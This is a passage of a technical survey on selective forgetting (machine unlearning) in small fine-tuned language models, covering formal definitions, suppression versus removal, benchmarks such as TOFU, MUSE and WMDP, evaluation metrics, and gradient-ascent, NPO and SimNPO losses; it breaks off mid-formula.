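# Selective forgetting in small fine-tuned language models: what is removed, what is only suppressed, and what it costs

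## What it means for a language model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, without retraining it from scratch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget chosen data "completely and quickly". Early work mostly concerned classifiers, which have a short, fixed list of possible outputs. Much of the recent work concerns language models, whose developers may want to remove private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge and leave everything else unchanged. Most published tests use small language models, which here means those with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

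### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers in the matrices that transform its internal representation of the text.

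Training sets them. For each position in a training text, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. Over a whole dataset this amounts to

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt (empty in ordinary pretraining) and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the text that should follow. Pretraining applies this objective to an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a far smaller set of chosen examples. For Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model and 45 billion for all the family's post-training,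 the stage that includes fine-tuning.

Language models are trained to predict text, and they learn facts because facts help with prediction. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 44-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthdate, university, employer and other details. After a name and the words "life began on", the model can favour the right date only if it has information about that person. The model first learned which dates were common overall, then stalled, and only later linked dates to names. The test sentences used wordings that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not produce the correct date by reciting a memorised sentence.

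Drawing on earlier studies, Zucchet and colleagues also describe how recall works. An early attention layer combines the pieces of the name into one representation. The feed-forward layers then act roughly like a lookup table, with the name as the key and the person's details as the value, and a late attention layer selects the detail relevant to the sentence. But the same weights serve many names at once, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that developers have no clean way to find and delete one piece of information in them, as they would delete a row from a database.

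### LoRA, and forgetting by accident

Fine-tuning every weight takes a great deal of memory. Many developers therefore use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, of size $d \times r$, and $A$, of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

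$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 64$, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3 per cent. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum as a single matrix, then later subtract $BA$ to recover $W_0$.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used LoRA at that rank to teach 800 facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each fact paired a medical term with its code in a standard catalogue. The model gave 2.8 per cent of the codes correctly before training and 71.9 per cent after 20 passes over the examples.

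The model also lost some correct answers as it learned new ones. In a parallel run on genetics terms, it had 43 codes right before training and got 24 of these wrong at some point during training. It was far less likely to lose the codes for terms included in the training examples than for terms left out. The sample is small, and a single wrong answer in 20 passes counted as a loss, but the effect is well known as catastrophic forgetting, the unplanned loss of old abilities while a model learns something new. Zucchet and colleagues also saw it in their much smaller model, where training on new people quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones.

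Selective forgetting differs from catastrophic forgetting in that someone chooses what the model should lose, and the attempt fails if the model also loses much else. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Many experiments teach a model some facts by fine-tuning and then try to make it forget them. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the field, point out that part of the loss in such experiments may be catastrophic forgetting, which any further training could have caused.

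### The formal goal

Three definitions fix what success would mean. The forget set $F$ is the part of the training data $D$ that the model should lose. The retain set $R$ is everything else, $D \setminus F$; in practice researchers often use a sample of it, or a substitute. The retrained reference is a model that the same training procedure produces from $R$ alone. An unlearned model should behave like this reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the exact version as

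$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

Here $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on all the data, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference, and $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a probability distribution over models. The definition needs distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of examples, end in slightly different models, so no single set of weights is the right answer. The definition is also demanding. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that giving the same answers as the reference on a finite list of prompts does not meet it.

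Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie close together. One common way to say how close, borrowed from the theory of differential privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Ren and colleagues put the goal in terms of outputs instead: among the output distributions a method can reach, find the one nearest to that of the retrained reference. This is easier to work with, and weaker. A method could in principle satisfy it by altering the prompt and leaving the weights alone.

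The retrained reference may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. If a developer deletes one article giving the date of a battle and ten others give the same date, a model trained on the remaining data will probably still produce it. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore describe the target of forgetting as the *additional* knowledge the model gained from the forget set. A model that refuses every question on the subject does not meet the definition, because the reference would not refuse.

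Sometimes, though, the developer wants the model to forget the date wherever it came from. The forget set is then only a sample of the material to be forgotten, and the proper reference is a model trained without any of that material. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the broader task. Yoon and colleagues want nearly the reverse, with "machine unlearning" reserved for the deletion of specific examples. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both, so a claim of success means little unless the reader knows which reference the researchers had in mind.

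### Why developers do not simply retrain

Retraining on the retain set meets the exact definition automatically, since data left out of training cannot influence the weights. The drawback is the cost of training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a comparatively modest case, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 15 days to train on 210 billion tokens using eight H100 graphics processors. At 2 dollars per processor-hour, the price *Olmo 3* (2025) assumes in its accounts, that comes to less than 6,000 dollars.

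Models meant for general use are trained on far more text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the final training runs of the Olmo 3 family took about 1.49 million processor-hours, including 1.05 million for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. The remaining 0.44 million hours cover the 7-billion-parameter model and the later training of both, and would cost nearly 900,000 dollars at the same price. A developer could handle deletion requests in batches, as Bogen and colleagues observe, but would still have to repeat the run for each batch. Outsiders who lack the original training data cannot retrain at all.

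Retraining is easier in two situations. If the unwanted material entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat that short stage without it. A developer who plans ahead can also divide the data into portions and save the model at intermediate points, so that deleting data requires retraining only from the last point saved before the model was trained on it. The best-known scheme of this kind is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It gives exact results, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that it cannot help with a model that has already finished training, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider its storage needs impractical for modern language models.

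The remaining methods are approximate, and most of them adjust the finished model with a short period of further training. In the older literature, "approximate" often came with a proof that the result lay within a stated distance of the retrained reference. Bogen and colleagues report that nearly all such proofs concern classifiers and similar models, and do not carry over readily to models that generate text. For language models, "approximate" usually means that the method is meant to match the reference and that experiments are needed to measure how close it comes.

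### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model gives the correct year a probability of 0.9 after the words "Her year of birth is". A developer then trains it to reply "I don't know" when asked when this woman was born, and it does. The training rewarded a different start to the answer, which doesn't require changing what the model predicts after "Her year of birth is", so the correct year may still have a probability close to 0.9 there. In that case the date is only suppressed, because the model no longer gives it when asked but its weights still encode it. If the date had been removed from the weights, the correct year would get no more probability than a model never trained on it would assign by guessing.

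A model's weights can hold a fact that the model doesn't express, even when nobody has tried to hide it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested for this "latent knowledge" before fine-tuning by sampling 50 answers per term and checking whether any contained the right code. In the 800-fact experiment, the model learned the codes that had appeared in these samples after an average of 2.9 training passes, against 11.4 for the rest. A correct code is unlikely to appear by chance when there are thousands of possibilities, but one correct year of birth in 50 answers would prove very little.

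Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether they are *intended* to remove unwanted material or to suppress it. The removal methods include running training in reverse on the forget set and subtracting from the weights a change associated with the unwanted material. The suppression group is larger and includes training a model to refuse or to give wrong answers, redirecting its internal activations, adding instructions to the prompt and blocking words at the output.

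Methods can be conveniently sorted by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it, but the intention is a poor guide to the result. Ren and colleagues themselves conclude that methods intended to remove knowledge may often only suppress it. Pan and Wang (2026) found that knowledge that 7- and 8-billion-parameter models seemed to have lost often returned during a conversation (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*). Yoon and colleagues draw the line differently, classing reversed training as suppression because it lowers the probability of certain outputs without guaranteeing that the model will resemble a retrained one.

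Whether LoRA can erase anything is disputed. Ren and colleagues argue that it cannot, whatever the training objective, because the original weights stay frozen. This is clearly true while the added matrices remain separate. But if a developer merges them into the original weights and releases only the sum, the original weights are no longer available, and whether the sum still encodes the fact must be tested by experiment.

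How much the difference between removal and suppression matters depends on why the model should forget. Privacy requests concern particular records, often under the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law, though Bogen and colleagues caution that lawyers still dispute whether this right applies to trained models. The natural standard for these requests is a model equivalent to one trained without the records, since a model that refuses to answer can still contain them. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, so a developer worried about infringing outputs needs the model to stop producing close copies, and suppression may sometimes be enough. For safety, the model must lose a whole capability, including whatever it could piece together from documents outside the forget set. Ren and colleagues think suppression may suffice for filtering harmful knowledge, which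 is easier to accept when the developer controls all access to the model than when anyone can download the weights and train them further.

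## How forgetting and general competence are measured

An experiment on forgetting must measure how much of the target material the model can still produce and how much of everything else it has kept. Researchers usually make both measurements with a benchmark, a published package of texts, questions and scoring rules. Four benchmarks appear repeatedly in work on small models.

### Four benchmarks

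*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for making a model forget fictitious authors. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, starting from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent). No pretraining text describes these authors, so the model can have learned about them only in fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore make the retrained reference by repeating only the fine-tuning, which takes little compute.

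TOFU also has three sets of questions about what the model should keep, each less closely related to the target than the last: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The sets are small; *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 400, 100 and 117 questions, respectively.

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) built the *LUME* benchmark from 393 short stories written by a language model, 405 invented biographies with made-up addresses and Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of each group is for forgetting. They fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the whole collection and released both. They chose invented stories over famous books because passages from famous books also appear elsewhere on the internet. The real biographies have a similar problem, since they come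 from a collection that OLMo's developers had already used in pretraining. Repeating the fine-tuning without them would therefore not produce a model that had never seen them.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses much longer texts: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Each is paired with a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data did not include those texts. The news is paired with Llama-2-7B, which was released before the articles were published, and the novels with ICLM-7B. For the novels, the retain set is a fan-written encyclopedia about the same fictional world, so a method has to remove the books but keep facts about them. Three of the six criteria concern the data owner: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to stay useful,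 including when the forget set is large and when removal requests arrive one after another.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous material would help attackers, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had specialists write multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to that material, such as its precursors and components. They report 4,157 questions, but the set in common use has 3,668. *TULIP* (2026) divides these into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an average score of 25 per cent.

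The model learned this material during pretraining rather than for the experiment, and there is no retrained reference to compare it with, so researchers usually aim for an accuracy near 25 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. The first inference holds only if the score is low because the knowledge is missing, not because the model has lost the ability to choose among options.

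### Measures of forgetting

**ROUGE-L** compares the model's answer with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the reference answer is "The father of Mirela Tonescu was a baker", which has eight words. The answer "Her dad made bread for a living" states the fact but contains only one of those words, "a", so it scores 1/8, or about 0.13. The answer "The father of Mirela Tonescu was a plumber" gets the fact wrong but contains seven of them, so it scores 7/8, or about 0.88. A string of nonsense words scores 0, which looks like perfect forgetting.

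*What Should Remain After Forgetting* (2026) also notes that ROUGE recall misses leaked paraphrases and counts gibberish as successful forgetting, so it adds a second language model to judge fluency and meaning. ROUGE recall also ignores anything the model adds after a correct answer. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) therefore compares the meaning of retain-set answers before and after unlearning, which can reveal invented additions that leave ROUGE recall unchanged.

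A model that has forgotten the data should score about the same as a reference model that never saw it, and that score is usually above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU's answers before Maini and colleagues trained it on the fictitious authors, probably because the answers repeat much of the wording of the questions, and 0.98 afterwards. In MUSE, the reference model, retrained without the material to be forgotten, scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about the news articles and 28.9 on questions about the novels.

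**The probability of the target answer** can be measured without having the model generate text. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain many tokens, so researchers take the root $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $|a|$ its number of tokens. An eight-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of only 0.43, but the root is 0.9. With this measure, researchers can detect that the right answer is still as probable as before even though the model has begun to give wrong ones. However, the measure covers only one wording, usually the one from training, and a forgetting method can make that wording improbable while leaving a paraphrase likely.

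**The truth ratio** was TOFU's answer to this problem. It compares a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde a$, with a set $W$ of wrong answers in the same style:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

If the paraphrase gets 0.4 and the wrong answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the right answer. A model with no information about the author should give a ratio nearer 1. A ratio far above 1 is also suspicious, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if its weights still carry information about which answer that is.

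Maini and colleagues compare an unlearned model with the retrained reference by computing the truth ratio for every forget-set question in both models and applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The resulting p-value is TOFU's "forget quality". A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which does not show that they are alike. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions of the 1 per cent task, it falls below 0.05 only when the gap exceeds about 0.30. With the 400 questions of the 10 per cent task, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. Cho, Hwang and colleagues report in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth* that forget quality is also highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers.

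**Membership inference** means guessing whether a text was in the training data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to texts they were trained on, so a simple attack labels a text as training data if its probability is unusually high. Researchers run the attack on the forget set and on similar texts that were not in the training data. They summarise the result as an AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random text from the forget set as more likely to be training data than a random text from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

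Lee and colleagues report the relative difference between the AUC of the unlearned model and that of the retrained reference, so the ideal is zero. On the news articles, the original model scored −99.8 per cent, meaning the attack identified the forget set almost perfectly. One method overshot to +108.1 per cent because it made the articles so improbable that they stood out again.

Membership inference tests whether particular texts were in the training data, not whether the model retains the facts in them, which it may also have learned from another source. The test also requires unseen texts of exactly the same kind for comparison, and preferably a reference model retrained without the texts to be deleted. A developer with a real deletion request will often have neither.

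**Extraction strength** measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A related measure, exact memorisation, is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before them. Neither measure gives more weight to the words that matter. If a model adds "baker" only after being given "The father of Mirela Tonescu was a", its extraction strength is just 0.125 (counting words as tokens), even though "baker" is the only word it needed to know.

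### Measures of competence

TOFU's "model utility", defined by Maini and colleagues, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: ROUGE-L, probability and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the three sets of questions the model should still answer. A single low value pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30. The measure covers little beyond short factual questions. It doesn't test reasoning or instruction following, and gibberish answers to forget-set questions don't affect it. *TULIP* uses the same name for a plain average of ROUGE-L recall, so the definition is worth checking.

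LUME and WMDP both check general competence with MMLU, a broader test made up of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model only has to rank the correct option above three others, so it can keep a respectable score even if its written answers deteriorate badly.

### Testing the measures themselves

Many imperfect measures of forgetting are in use, so Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 measures on models whose training history they knew. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and the 10 per cent version of TOFU. They also rephrased the questions, because TOFU's own evaluation reuses the training questions.

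They first trained 60 models, half of them on the target facts, presented as questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. Some of the other 30 learned wrong answers or celebrity biographies instead. A faithful measure should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts, and an AUC again shows how well it separates the two groups.

The second experiment used roughly 400 models, each unlearned with one of eight methods. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their utility, along with any that still had the knowledge according to the measure being tested. They quantised the rest, storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits. Quantisation adds no knowledge, so if a measure then shows more knowledge than before, it must have missed some earlier. They also tested for relearning, the return of forgotten knowledge after further training, by training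 the models for one pass over the forget set. A measure scores 0.5 if this training raises it twice as much in the unlearned model as in a model that never saw the material.

| Measure | Separates models with and without the knowledge | Stable under quantisation | Stable under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
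| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (four versions) | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

Extraction strength performed best, even though it doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. The truth ratio was the best at detecting knowledge in ordinary models, but in unlearned models it often missed knowledge that came back quickly. Most versions of membership inference showed the same pattern.

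An earlier comparison reached the same conclusion about extraction strength with a different method. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) used Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B to test whether scores on five measures after an attack stayed proportional to the scores before it. Extraction strength was the most robust overall, and ROUGE was the least robust to relearning.

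Both studies used TOFU-style questions, so the exact scores may not carry over to other material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. ROUGE-L scored 0.92 overall in that test, compared with 0.70 in the table.

### What multiple-choice accuracy hides

These tests do not cover WMDP, and most work on it relies on multiple-choice accuracy. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what that measure misses by applying 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct, with the biosecurity part of WMDP as the target. They recorded which option each resulting model ranked highest, and also had it write an answer, which a separate model compared with the correct one. To measure general competence, they used MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, and added two tests with written answers, one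 on following instructions and one on school mathematics.

Models trained with negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) had almost the same accuracy on WMDP, 28 and 27 per cent, both close to guessing, but their outputs differed. NPO trains the model to make forget-set text less probable. It pushed the scores of all four option letters down to nearly the same level, and the tokens that now ranked highest were meaningless. RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction. It kept the letters among the high-ranking tokens but changed their order. On a sample question, the NPO model repeated one meaningless string, and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant sentence in ordinary words.

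NPO also did much worse than RMU on the written tests of competence, although Fan and colleagues found the two similar on the multiple-choice tests taken together. On MMLU alone, NPO scored 0.46 and RMU 0.60, so multiple-choice tests can detect some of this damage.

Methods that train a model to refuse looked weak when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, perhaps because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" can still rank the correct letter first. Their results on written answers varied much more. The best of these methods kept scores in mathematics and instruction-following close to those of the original model.

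In the written test, Fan and colleagues put two worked examples in each prompt to keep the answers within the listed options, so the model was not writing freely. Gibberish also passes the test because it never implies the correct answer. Written answers, like ROUGE scores, therefore need to be paired with a check on fluency or competence.

### Forgetting at equal competence

Every method has settings that control its strength, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the weight on the retain set. Stronger settings usually reduce both the target knowledge and general competence. Maini and colleagues plot this as a path, with forget quality on the vertical axis and model utility on the horizontal one. Ideally the path would go straight up, but in their experiments it mostly went up and to the left, meaning that models lost utility as forget quality rose. Each point on the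 path is a different model that a researcher could have chosen to report.

A forgetting score alone thus depends largely on when the researchers stopped the unlearning process. In the MUSE experiments, plain gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, reduced knowledge of the news articles to zero, well below the retrained reference. It also reduced knowledge of the retain set to zero, which made the model useless, yet it would have ranked first on the forgetting score alone.

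Wang and colleagues deal with this by blending the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

They mix the original weights back into each model, adjusting $\alpha$ until all the models perform equally well on the material they should keep, and then compare how much each has forgotten. In one comparison, gradient ascent had removed more and NPO had retained more, so it was unclear which was better. At equal retention, NPO had forgotten more of the target material. *GRU* (2025) repeats such comparisons at 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the original performance, which also shows whether the ranking of methods depends on the level chosen. However, the blended model differs slightly from the one the method produced, and mixing in the old weights can restore some of the target knowledge.

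One simpler approach, which Lee and colleagues use for most methods, is to stop at the first pass where performance on the retain set drops below that of the retrained reference. Another, used in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), is to select settings by the harmonic mean of model utility and forget quality, which rules out both models that have forgotten almost nothing and models that have collapsed. But combined scores depend heavily on which measures they include. In the ranking by Dorna and colleagues, one method moved from last place to first when they left out the privacy measures.

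To compare models at equal competence, researchers must also choose which competence to measure. If they match two models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the comparison will still favour a method that mainly damages written answers.

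## Training the model to make the forgotten text less likely

Training raises the probability of a text, so an obvious way to make a model forget the text is to lower its probability again. Most methods of this kind minimise a loss with two parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,[\ell_f(y \mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\,[\ell_r(y \mid x)].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $F$ and $R$ for the forget and retain sets, $x$ for a question or opening passage and $y$ for the text that follows. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets, the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as it loses what it should keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and researchers designed most later ones to fix a particular failure of an earlier one.

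### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss and has no retain part:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text $y$. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were to their knowledge the first to use it on chosen passages in a language model. They worked with GPT-Neo models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and with 200-token passages from the pretraining data. A passage counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text.

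The larger models lost little or nothing on standard tests. In one extreme case, the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved from 57.4 to 67.5 per cent on a word-prediction test. But forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage. Jang and colleagues reduced it by working through the passages in smaller groups.

The arithmetic of a single step explains much of the danger. Before it outputs probabilities, a model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the logits could be adjusted directly, one step of gradient ascent against a target token $y$ would change them by

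$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. While the target has a probability of 0.95, the push on its logit is only $0.05\eta$. Once the probability has dropped to 0.01, the push is $0.99\eta$. In ordinary training the updates shrink as the model gets the answer right, but here they grow as the model forgets and then stay large. The loss has no minimum either, since the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely.

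Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat (7 billion parameters). In the 1 per cent task, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. In the 5 and 10 per cent tasks, it peaked below 0.05 and then fell. Stopping early would help, but the right moment to stop varied between cases with no discernible pattern.

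*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that answered a question about a fictitious author's parents by repeating the word "always". Its probability, ROUGE-L and inverted truth ratio scores were all zero, the same scores that perfect forgetting would get.

### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

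$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

A common alternative for the second part penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. It covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one in the text. Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent and both of these variants as baselines for TOFU, and concluded that all three were weak.

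At the start of training, the model still predicts the retain set as well as before, so the retain part of the loss has little or nothing to correct and begins to act only after those predictions have worsened. The forget part affects the updates from the first step and has no lower limit. Li and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which the forget part dominated the updates for this reason.

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) reran several of these methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a benchmark of facts about prominent people. Gradient ascent cut the score for target knowledge from 80.1 to 8.1 and the score for general competence from 63.5 to 24.5. Gradient difference cut them to 9.2 and 28.0, so the retain term prevented very little of the loss in general competence.

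A good retain set can also be hard to find, and Hu and colleagues warn that whichever texts a developer chooses will bias the model towards the subject of those texts. Their method needs no retain set. Within each forget text, it suppresses only the tokens that are least predictable to the model, often names and dates, and keeps the predictions for the remaining tokens stable.

### Negative preference optimization

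Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss itself. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected answer, which here is the text to be forgotten:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

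Here $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive setting. As the probability of the text approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor

$$w = 2\sigma(\beta r), \qquad r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $r$ is the change in the text's log-probability since the start, a negative number once forgetting is under way.

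This example uses $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer of 20 tokens, each with an initial probability of 0.95. At the start, $r = 0$ and the factor is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent make the same update. When $r = -10$, the average token probability has fallen to about 0.58 and the factor is about 0.54. When $r = -50$, the average probability is about 0.08 and the factor is about 0.013, so NPO's update is about one seventy-fifth the size of gradient ascent's. If $\beta$ were close to zero, the factor would stay near 1 throughout, and NPO would be nearly the same as gradient ascent.

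Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-class model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof does not extend to language models, though their experiments at 7 billion parameters showed the same contrast. On TOFU's 10 per cent task, NPO with a retain term was the only method that raised forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving model utility.

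The retain term also helped with forgetting. Forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, but was lower again at a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, leaving a model that answers fluently but wrongly, much as the retrained reference does.

NPO's gentler updates also remove less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured the effect of each update on TOFU with Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B, and found that gradient ascent acted more strongly on the target data than NPO did. In Hu and colleagues' test of an 8-billion-parameter model, NPO with a retain term kept general competence at 60.5, close to the original 63.5, but the score for target knowledge fell only to 50.6.

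### SimNPO

NPO compares the model with its starting point, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that this comparison misallocates the training effort. Suppose two answers now have the same log-probability, −20, but one began at −1 and the other at −15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.26 for the first and 0.76 for the second. NPO therefore pushes less on the answer that the model had memorised more firmly, although that answer probably needs a stronger push.

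NPO also forgot longer answers better on TOFU's 5 per cent task, reaching a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. The factor starts at 1 for every answer, so the first pass over the data is close to plain gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues observed that much of the utility loss happened early.

SimNPO drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length $|y|$. With its optional margin set to zero, as is usual, the loss is

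$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right).$$

If $q = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the length-adjusted probability that TOFU also uses, the factor on the gradient-ascent update becomes

$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}.$$

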